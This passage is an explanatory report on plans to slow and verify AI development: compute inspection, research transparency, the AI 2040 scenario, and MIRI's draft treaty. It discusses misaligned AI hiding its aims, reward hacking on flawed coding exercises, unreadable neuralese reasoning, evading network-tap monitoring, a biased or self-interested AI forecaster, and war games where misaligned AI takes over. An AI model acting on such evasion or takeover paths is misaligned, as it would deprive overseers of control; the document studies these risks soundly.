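Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are computing. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a chip answering a customer mostly sends out text. Inspectors could therefore limit how much data leaves each rack, a cabinet of connected chips. Suppose they set the limit at 10 megabytes a second. One complete update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would then take

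10¹² / 10⁷ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours, and a normal training run needs many thousands of updates. The limit would not stop every kind of training. Engineers have already trained a model with 72 billion weights using updates compressed about 146-fold. If similar compression worked for the larger model, the 28 hours would fall to under an hour.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a more direct check:

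1. The operator of a data center commits in advance to a record of its computations, so that it cannot rewrite the record later.
2. Devices called network taps copy the data passing between the chips.
3. Inspectors select some of the recorded computations at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection repeat those computations.
5. Inspectors compare the results with the copied data. A mismatch means that the chips may have done something the operator did not declare.

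The computers that repeat the work have no outside connection because the records may contain customers' conversations or company secrets. A data center may perform billions of computations, but these computers need to repeat very few of them. About 3,000 random samples give a 95% chance of catching a cheater who falsifies one computation in a thousand, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to an AI system's track record. But the sampling only works if the taps capture all the data, and a cheater would try to send data by a route without a tap.

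This technology would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. The team's list of unfinished work, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, includes equipment to convert existing data centers so they can run models but not train them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building test sites and a fully verifiable data center, so there is no working demonstration yet.

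AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait. Inspectors could work on site, question employees and examine the hardware by hand, which would make it very hard to hide an unapproved training run. These simple methods might be enough for the opening pause, when almost any large training run is a violation. They would be less useful after training resumes, because inspectors would have to judge whether a permitted run stays below the ceiling.

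Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion center. Much of the equipment is still in development, so these figures could be well off. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be a small part of what companies spend on chips. Timing is more likely to be a problem than cost, because a government that waits for a crisis before ordering the equipment may have to go without it for a year or two.

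### Total research transparency

AI 2040 relies on *total research transparency* to show whether a new training method is dangerous, because network taps and chip counts cannot. Under this rule, companies publish nearly everything about how they develop their models. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra of METR summarises the rule as letting everyone see whatever an AI researcher inside a company can see and run any experiment that researcher can run. The model weights stay secret, even from the researchers, and so do customers' conversations.

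Suppose a company starts to train models that reason in a form humans cannot read. Under the rule, its code and results are public, so researchers at rival companies and in other countries can study the method and repeat the experiments. If they think the method is dangerous, their governments raise the matter and may agree to ban it. Each government then enforces the ban on its own companies and can see whether the others do the same, so the arrangement needs no world regulator.

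Transparency would also reduce the reward for inventing better methods, because competitors could copy them immediately. Progress would then come mostly from adding chips. The team prefers this because the parties can count and guard chips but cannot take back an idea once it has spread.

Cotra supports her case with METR's experience investigating AI companies from outside. To prepare a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to decide in advance what to ask and show why each question mattered. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. In one exercise, a single METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks and could not tell his manager how it was going.

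Public research would let outsiders notice problems they had not thought to ask about, and enforcement would be simple because anyone could look at what a company was doing. Customers and governments could also check more easily whether a company had trained its models to secretly serve its own leaders. The redactions in METR's later review of Anthropic's acceleration also illustrate the difficulty Cotra describes.

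Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects that governments will have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

Publishing everything could also discourage safety research, because a company that paid for a discovery would share the benefit with its rivals. AI 2040 suggests large public subsidies to compensate. Governments would then have to decide which safety research to fund, and transparency would help them decide but wouldn't be enough by itself.

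### Mutually assured compute destruction

Arms-control agreements often fail. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown of AI breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

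A breakdown could leave the world worse off than before the agreement, because companies would have kept building data centers in the meantime. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so an intelligence explosion would go faster. *Mutually assured compute destruction* is supposed to prevent this in several steps:

1. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, on China's border, and China builds its own in Canada.
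2. Each country keeps a smaller, agreed stock of chips in storage at home, in proportion to what it had before the agreement.
3. If the agreement collapses, each country can move quickly to seize the other's data centers next door.
4. The owners destroy their chips before they leave, so that the rival gets nothing.
5. Both countries go back to their stored chips and to roughly the balance of power that existed before.

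Placing the data centers near the rival makes them hard to defend, so the owner has more reason to destroy them than to fight over them. AI 2040 warns that if the sites were farther away, the two countries might go to war over the chips, or one might keep its own instead of destroying them. The arrangement needs demolition equipment that works at short notice and is protected against both sabotage and mistaken use by a nervous commander. It also needs an American president willing to put much of the country's most valuable industry within reach of the Chinese army.

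The destruction would return only the number of chips to its old level. Years of published research would survive, so the stored chips could run better training methods than existed when the agreement began.

### What hidden chips could do

Published research also raises the question of the hidden chips. Suppose 1.5% of all chips stay hidden, their number never changes, and the declared stock doubles every year. After *t* years, the hidden stock as a share of the declared stock is

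1.5 / (98.5 × 2ᵗ).

The share is about 1.5% at the start and 0.05% after five years. If hidden and declared AI systems came into conflict at that point, the declared side could use about two thousand times as many chips for defence.

But a shrinking share does not prove safety, because the hidden chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If better algorithms multiply what each chip can do by *a* every year, then after *t* years the hidden chips can do as much as

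1.5 × *a*ᵗ

percent of all chips could have done at the start. The following table, with invented rates of improvement, compares the hidden chips with the declared stock at the start. Its last column assumes that a covert intelligence explosion would have needed a tenth of that stock. This threshold is also invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| Yearly improvement from algorithms | Capacity of hidden chips after five years, compared with the declared stock at the start | Years until hidden chips reach the assumed threshold |
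|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4% | 10.3 |
| 1.5 times | 12% | 4.6 |
| 2 times | 49% | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 370% | 1.7 |

Slowing algorithmic progress lengthens the wait more than better chip tracing does. If 1.5% of chips stay hidden and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, the wait is 4.6 years. Better tracing that leaves only 0.5% hidden extends it to about seven years, while slowing the improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year, with 1.5% still hidden, more than doubles the original 4.6 years.

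Kokotajlo's team calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. In this example, that is true only if algorithms improve by about a fifth a year. The team's own model is more detailed, and a real covert project would face further problems, such as chips wearing out. Even so, one of the scenario's co-authors estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the agreement or forces the parties to abandon it. Most of this risk depends on how well governments can slow algorithmic progress while companies publish their algorithms.

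### Publishing research or restricting it

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that controlling data centers is not enough. Researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and inspectors could not watch every machine that might run it. The critic pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread because Google published it. The critic proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and making it a serious crime to leak it, as governments already do for nuclear weapons. The United States and China would also have officials working in each other's laboratories.

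Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. He was open to them if governments had the will and could limit the damage. Another participant argued that if the two governments alone learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. The critic accepted that this would probably still end in disaster, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery.

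AI 2040 roughly estimates that with total research transparency, covert projects could use about 38% of all progress in capability, and the outside world would receive about 90% of the information that matters for decisions about safety. If auditors released only selected information, these figures would fall to about 24% and 40%. If they released almost nothing, the figures would be about 7% and 0%. Tighter secrecy would therefore give covert projects less to use, but it would also leave fewer people able to judge whether the ceiling was in the right place.

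Critics also doubt that publication would discourage research as much as the team hopes. A company can still profit from being first to use a discovery, and many researchers want credit for their ideas. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's co-authors, seems to agree. In the same discussion, a commenter from a podcast that had interviewed him quoted him as saying that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. The podcast was probably *Buying Into the Singularity*, where he and another co-author explained the scenario.

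Others would control the supply of chips instead, arguing that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. One participant proposed heavy limits on new chips while algorithms kept improving, but more slowly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another would go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. This participant estimated that if the agreement then failed, the countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry before they could race again.

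Kokotajlo thought this proposal was plausibly as good as AI 2040 or better, but worried about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage in a world with enormous declared data centers, but it could be decisive if everyone else had destroyed their chips, especially after ten years of secret work on algorithms. The proposal's defender answered that governments frightened enough to dismantle the industry would be unlikely to cheat and that spies would probably find any covert project, and added that a hidden superintelligence would have far more robots and chips to seize in the world of AI 2040.

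Both plans depend on whether a small hidden stock of chips could produce superintelligence before the agreement ends. If advances in algorithms mostly require huge experiments, covert projects will fall behind and AI 2040's open research is reasonably safe. If a few thousand chips are enough for a breakthrough, open research is dangerous and limits on large data centers are also inadequate. Evidence from today's AI may not settle this, since nobody has tried to make progress for ten years on a small, fixed number of chips.

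### The judgement of those in charge

Inspectors can confirm that every declared chip is in its place and running an approved program. Even if they did this perfectly, people would still make the main decisions, such as which programs to approve, and inspections could not show whether those decisions were right.

One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagined how this might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about a new training dataset, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the company's model seems subtly more intelligent, though standard tests do not show it. The American agency has only 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about a biased European model and a data center that harms fish. By the time the agency begins talks with India, other companies have copied the method. A month later, some tests suggest that models trained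 this way are more likely to scheme. The warning takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war. All this happens without anyone hiding chips, and nearly all the relevant research is public. The participant doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

The team hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians foresee the consequences of their decisions. Transparency would also help, because outside experts could object to a method before it spread. But officials can ignore a good forecast, and someone would have to judge whether the AI forecasters were trustworthy.

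Mutual inspection works best when the two countries want different things, because each then has a reason to expose the other for secretly exceeding the ceiling. If both governments want faster growth, they can agree to raise the ceiling before the safety research is ready, and inspectors will find that both are complying.

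## AI 2040: the pause at expert-level AI and the transfer of authority

Inspections let each government check that the other is keeping to the agreed ceiling on AI capability. The governments still have to decide how fast to raise the ceiling and when it is safe to remove it. In AI 2040, they raise it slowly in the early 2030s, hold it for several years at the level of the best human experts, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

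### The timeline from 2029 to 2040

The agreement starts in 2029 with a pause of about six months in AI development while engineers set up the monitoring. Kokotajlo described the next stage in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Without the agreement, companies' AI would have matched top experts in 2030 and soon surpassed them. Under the agreement, AI approaches that level over several years and reaches it in the mid-2030s, when development stops again. Elsewhere in the interview, he puts this second pause in the late 2030s.

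The pause is set at "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning a system as good as a top human expert at practically every profession. This is a higher bar than human-level AI in the ordinary sense, which only has to match skilled people. One such system could do the work of the best tax lawyer, chip designer and epidemiologist.

Kokotajlo would pause at expert-level AI because he thinks such systems are capable enough to transform the economy, but people can probably still check their work and control them with fairly ordinary techniques. Until people have grounds to trust the systems, safety depends on keeping them in secured data centers, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do.

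### Alignment research during the pause

Some people at AI companies think a delay of a few months would be enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo thinks it would take more than a year, and he is not sure that even a decade would be enough. A misaligned system may hide its aims, so developers might get no early failures to learn from. The way AI works may also change several times before superintelligence, and after each change developers might have to discard a training run and start again.

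Safe methods may also be less efficient. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words, which people can read. Researchers use the term *neuralese* for an alternative in which a model passes its internal numerical states directly to its later self. Kokotajlo supposes that neuralese might be five times as efficient. A developer that kept readable reasoning would then need five times the compute for the same result. If its compute doubled every year, it would have to wait

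log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 years

to catch up. No company with a lead of a few months could accept that delay, but a ten-year agreement leaves room for it.

In the scenario, developers first improve the monitoring. They train some AI systems to do something suspicious without being caught, and whenever one succeeds, engineers fix the weakness it exploited.

The developers will probably find that their systems are misaligned in undramatic ways, such as sometimes being dishonest. They then have time to test and retrain the systems many times, much like in Anthropic's bumpers proposal. They can also clean up the training data. Some of today's coding exercises are impossible to solve as intended, so a model can only earn its reward by cheating. Companies already remove such exercises, but this is not their highest priority while they are racing each other.

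Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of heavy investment in this work could produce systems that are "non-robustly virtuous". Such a system has a concept of honesty close to the human one and acts on it, but nobody can guarantee it will do so in every future situation. He thinks this would be good enough for the systems to take over alignment research.

He doubts that humans alone could finish that research in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as humans, could finish it in a few. They might replace today's neural networks with designs that mathematicians can prove things about. Alternatively, each generation of systems might build a more trustworthy successor, though Bowkis and colleagues warned that such a chain could pass errors along.

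A billion researchers who each think 100 times as fast as a human would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking in a year, but they would still have to wait for experiments. For each of them, a three-month training run would be the equivalent of a 25-year wait.

### From research to nuclear weapons

Deference in AI 2040 starts with this research and extends, around 2040, to what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. AI systems get the final say over a few matters where a bad human decision could be catastrophic, and nuclear weapons are the main example. Humans keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. But if someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses to launch them.

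Governments make this transfer before anyone builds superintelligence. Alexander argues that the main dangers of waiting, such as a broken agreement or a nuclear war, come from people doing bad things. If trustworthy AI can prevent these, the world can take much longer to build superintelligence. In the story, the AI systems start an intelligence explosion soon after the transfer, but he says this is only for narrative flow. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of aligning a superintelligence, he thinks people should give them that long.

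The evidence that the authors want rises with the power at stake:

| What AI systems may do | Evidence wanted first |
|---|---|
| Work under constant monitoring | Human and AI testers have tried hard to defeat the monitoring and failed |
| Do alignment research without step-by-step checks | Examination of the model's internal workings reveals no hidden plotting, and researchers can explain how training made it honest |
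| Have the final say over nuclear weapons | People are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, ideally because of a mathematical proof |
| Build superintelligence | The alignment method provably works for superintelligence as well |

If alignment remains unsolved, the governments can extend the pause for as long as necessary. Kokotajlo stresses that nothing in the agreement forces them to hand over authority or build superintelligence by a certain date.

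Even a proof would cover only what mathematicians could define precisely. They might prove that a system never sends a launch command without a valid code, but a launch "for no reason" is much harder to define.

People must also decide whose values the systems should have. An AI could follow its government's orders, follow the general will of humanity, or search for moral truths on its own. Astral Codex Ten expects that each country would give its systems its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AI systems would then settle conflicts through economic bargaining that humans could not understand.

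### The economy during the pause

During the pause, AI stops becoming more capable, but companies keep making more copies of it and building robots for it to run. A passage from the scenario, quoted in Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, describes 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed in 2033. Together they do as much work as about 5 billion people working 40-hour weeks at human speed. Factories could double the number of AI workers once or twice a year, while the number of human workers grows by a few percent a year at most. In the scenario, yearly economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33.

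Growth at this speed could upset the balance of power between countries. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times larger after a decade. In the scenario, governments therefore cap growth at about one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of tradable permits for compute and robots, much as some governments limit pollution.

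The permits raise a lot of money, which the American government pays out as a citizen's dividend starting in 2033. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans are in paid work. The government later extends the dividend to people in other countries at a lower rate. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the lower rate is the team's forecast of what politicians would do, and that in the long run the team would want everyone to receive the same amount.

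According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubles every year would only quadruple. The rest would have to come from the dividend taking a larger share of the economy, or from how the AI Futures Project measures prices when nearly everything else is getting cheaper. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to how much more people could buy. A more useful figure comes from a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the project's *AI 2040* announcement, which says that the world economy and the average person's wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s in the project's economic model. This averages about 70% a year, which is below the cap.

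AI 2040 argues that this abundance would make the delay bearable. People would have a high income without working, new houses built by robots, and cures for many diseases. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035, earlier than many opponents of a slowdown would hope for if there were no slowdown. Each year, countries would also have more to lose if the agreement collapsed, since they would then destroy their new data centers.

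Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that the economic case is weak even if one accepts the technology forecasts, and he therefore also questions the policy recommendations that depend on it. A model by Epoch AI, which assumes that AI can eventually automate any task, predicts growth of 6% to 60% a year while automation is under way, or 2 to 20 times the recent 3%. Even the top of that range is below the 85% in the scenario. At 6%, the economy would take about twelve years to double. The cap would then have no effect, the permits would raise little money, and a long pause would be harder to justify to voters, though fewer of them would have lost their jobs.

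The assumption about chips is closer to current trends. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would be about 98 times as large after five years, compared with 32 times if they doubled each year. The cap would therefore slow the chip industry, but not by much in the first few years.

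The change would be hard to live through even with more money. Kokotajlo expects people to find the period "very bewildering and scary", with new political factions and ideologies replacing old ones. People also lose some of their power when they lose their work. A government that needs its citizens as workers and soldiers has a reason to keep them content, and this reason weakens when AI does the work. The dividend replaces their wages but not that bargaining power, because a government could later cut the dividend. AI 2040 expresses hope that public information about AI training and honest AI advisers would help voters notice such a threat and act in time.

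### Why the authors do not wait longer

AI 2040 proposes a pause of about ten years. A pause of thirty or fifty years could give more time to make alignment safer, but agreements tend to collapse, covert projects continue, and training gets cheaper. Kokotajlo says the team's modelling gave an optimum not far from ten years, but that he would adjust the length as new evidence came in, extending it if alignment was going badly and perhaps shortening it if alignment looked very good and the next American government intended to end the pause anyway.

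Kokotajlo argues that covert projects are also a reason to keep raising the ceiling on AI capabilities. The public projects can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a covert project, but it will eventually catch up if they stop. He thinks they should still go slowly, because the covert project is probably making much of its progress by stealing from them.

Falling compute requirements for training would eventually make the agreement impossible to check. According to the think tank CNAS (2024), better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models every eight to nine months. If that continued for ten years, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about six, and inspectors could not search every place that might hold them. If the agreement slowed the improvement to one halving every two years, the run would still need about 3,100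 chips after ten years. This is another reason the plan depends on slowing algorithmic progress.

These pressures make the promise to extend the pause less reassuring. If an agreement has a 50% chance of failing within ten years, as one of Kokotajlo's co-authors estimates, another five years at the same yearly rate would add a 29% chance of collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going ahead now carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, that five more years of research would cut this to 5%, and that a collapse would raise it to 50%. The risk from waiting is then

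0.71 × 5% + 0.29 × 50% ≈ 18%.

In this example, officials who wanted the lowest risk would go ahead with systems they knew had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If going ahead now carried a 30% risk, they should wait. The agreement allows the governments to do so, although waiting would still carry risk.

### The authors' odds and the war games

The plan's authors give a 5% to 20% chance that governments will carry out something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though different people give different answers. He compared this risk to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and defended the plan only as the least bad one the team knows of.

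Together these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments carry out the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment if they carried out the plan very well. But he does not expect them to do that, so overall he thinks they will not solve it in time.

He has slightly stronger evidence that an agreement would help. His team has run about 100 war games, in which participants play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. Most games begin a few months before companies automate AI research. The usual result is a race in which the AI systems could easily take over if they were misaligned. In about ten games, the players began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to follow a plan like AI 2040, and those games went much better on average.

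Some of those ten games still ended badly. In about two of them, the players limited compute but did not require companies to open up their research. The limits became so tight that few people could work with the AI systems, and alignment research made little progress. A new government then removed the limits, companies rushed to build superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

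These games are weak evidence about how likely different outcomes are, partly because in many of them the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned. The games are more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, and in these cases it failed because of choices governments made.

### Can the transfer be undone?

If the agreement breaks down, the parties can destroy the new chips. Taking back control of nuclear weapons from an AI would be much harder. The AI is meant to refuse a leader who wants to misuse the weapons, and such a leader might first order it to give them back. If the AI had to obey that order, it would offer no protection, but if it could refuse, the transfer might be permanent.

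A government could require several institutions to agree before it took the weapons back. That would help against a single bad leader, but the AI would still have to judge whether the institutions had agreed freely or under threat.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the transfer happens only once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, and that such systems would continue to let humans make policy. Human control over policy would then depend partly on the continued goodwill of the AI systems that hold the weapons. This may be safer than leaving the weapons with human leaders if people have judged the systems correctly, but if they are wrong, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

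### Who decides that the evidence is good enough?

Kokotajlo thinks the plan would most likely fail because regulators approve a dangerous system they wrongly believe is safe. He worries most about the early years of the agreement, before regulators have gained experience and scientists have had time to study the problem. He says researchers at MIRI also expect a failure at this stage. They think officials would approve systems that only seem aligned, so the world would never get the honest AI researchers that the rest of the plan depends on.

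His main reply is total research transparency, which would let outsiders look for mistakes in a safety case. They may still miss some because everyone relies on the same tests. A weak regulator could also approve a dangerous system despite good advice from abroad, since other countries can only argue, bargain or threaten.

The AI forecasters meant to help regulators and voters would also influence the decision to trust AI with more authority. A misaligned forecaster might recommend the transfer for its own reasons.

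Even a small bias could matter if millions of people relied on the same systems. Kokotajlo described an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to help someone choose between a better-paid job and one they were more passionate about. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job when Anthropic, its developer, offered it than when OpenAI did.

AI 2040 proposes to reduce this danger by publishing how companies train their systems, spreading AI among many competing companies, and banning AI with extreme powers of persuasion. People could then compare advice from several systems and look for hidden loyalties in their training. The comparison would be less useful if the companies had all copied the same published methods and their systems shared the same flaws. A forecaster can earn trust on questions that are settled within months, such as next year's unemployment rate, but nobody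 can check how an AI would behave with control of nuclear weapons before giving it that control.

People might also ignore good advice. In one of the war games, AI systems at several companies said they probably could not align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies were afraid of losing to their rivals, so they told the AI systems to go faster.

### The demands on government

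The plan in AI 2040 depends on good decisions from several successive American governments. An agreement made in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 before the transfer around 2040. At each election, a candidate could promise to end the pause, as the new government did in the failed war games.

A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argued that politicians would not begin to follow the plan. They would first have to believe that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy, and most treat the two policies as separate. If they did come to believe both, the reader expected the American government to take over the AI companies, because a takeover would be a simpler promise to angry voters and governments do not leave such dangerous technology in private hands. AI 2040 aims to spread AI among many companies, and a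 takeover would undermine that aim because one government would control the best American systems.

Kokotajlo accepts that the plan is unlikely, but he argues that what is politically possible can change quickly. His example is the Trump administration, which opposed all AI regulation and then ordered a stop to the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could get around its safeguards. In the war games, too, the United States and China often agree to shut down AI after an alarming incident, though usually too late.

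These examples show that governments can act suddenly when they are frightened. AI 2040 also depends on them staying careful for ten years while AI makes their citizens rich and no disaster happens, which is harder. Kokotajlo says he might advocate shutting down AI development instead if he became convinced that governments could keep stable agreements for decades.

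## Plans that stop earlier: MIRI's draft treaty and Keep the Future Human

In AI 2040, people rely on human-level AI to finish the alignment research. Two plans from 2025 would stop before that stage. A draft treaty by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt development before any AI could automate AI research. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would allow general AI of roughly human ability as long as it remains a tool that people direct. Aguirre works with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, but the opinions in the essay are his own.

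### Why not let human-level AI do the alignment research?

Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems doing the research would solve alignment in time. The first human-level systems may be too weak to solve it quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but they would also be more dangerous to build. Developers would need to either align the systems or get useful work out of misaligned ones, and they would need good reasons to believe they had succeeded. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if companies took far more care than they do now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

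The plans also stop early for practical reasons. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer that plans to stop just short of danger may overshoot. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train.

Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. If that count is roughly right, inspectors under a treaty signed now would have to supervise the work of existing models as well as look for new training runs. Scher and colleagues expected the supervision to be much harder.

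Aguirre accepts that human-level AI might be manageable, since the world already manages billions of intelligent people. But he doubts that AI would stay at that level, because developers compete for profit and power, users are under pressure to keep up, and the systems themselves could design better ones.

He compares the human supervisors to a chief executive whose staff work a hundred times as fast as he does, so that they do about five months of work in each of his working days. He is equally sceptical of a chain in which each AI aligns the next. He imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who will look after the fern only if he happens to care about ferns. The story illustrates how such a chain could fail, but it doesn't show that it must, because an AI that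 trains its successor has much more influence over what the successor wants than a first-grader has over a second-grader.

### The limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead MIRI's draft treaty as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed rules. Every member country would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

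The limits depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model from before the treaty | Illegal |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it first |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous, and better methods keep letting a run of the same size produce a more capable model. The rule on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many were open-weight, and nobody can withdraw those, but inspectors could still prevent large changes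 to them.

A developer whose training run needs approval shows the inspectors its code and data and uses only training methods from an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

The rules on chips support these limits. Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person owns that many. Running at half of their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, they perform about

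16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

A small unmonitored cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. It could therefore do modest training, but an illegal run would be too slow to be practical.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centers with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip rule would therefore depend heavily on sales records and on each government's willingness to search its own territory.

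At declared sites, inspectors would use much the same methods as in AI 2040, such as repeating some of the computations and limiting the data that passes between chips. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The United States and China would both have to agree to sales of chip-making equipment, because a country might otherwise join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

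### Research, inspections and countries outside the treaty

Limits on compute would not stop progress if researchers kept finding methods that needed less of it. The treaty therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on more efficient chips. The technical body decides which of these topics governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members may not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal if it does not make AI more capable in general.

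American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could plausibly track that many. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

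A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus and has only two members at first, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because these are the two countries most able to run a covert project. Each could still monitor the other through spies, satellites and whistleblowers, and other members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Refusing an inspection would also arouse suspicion. The treaty could remove the veto by barring a host from voting on inspections of its own sites, if both governments would accept that.

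Countries outside the treaty cannot buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members. If they try to build superintelligence, they face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time. A government that leaves in order to race would have little reason to comply, apart from the threat of force.

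Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership in the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the rules, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### When the halt could end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt could end when:

- alignment researchers have been solving problems successfully for years;
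- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully.

World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. The United States and China would both have to consent to any change to the treaty.

Expert agreement may be the hardest condition to meet, because the experts would have to judge methods for a kind of system that nobody had been allowed to build. They could study existing models, and the technical body could permit some larger runs for safety evaluations, but the experts would still have to guess how well the results apply to superintelligence. A long halt would give them more time to improve that guess, but ending the halt would still mean relying on it.

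### Building an off switch first

MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, describes how governments could prepare before agreeing to stop. They would first build an "off switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody restarted them. They would decide separately whether to use it.

MIRI thinks an alarming incident could prompt governments to act, though they could also act without one. They might begin with a short pause, in the United States alone or internationally, and use the time to negotiate a long halt. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could continue throughout.

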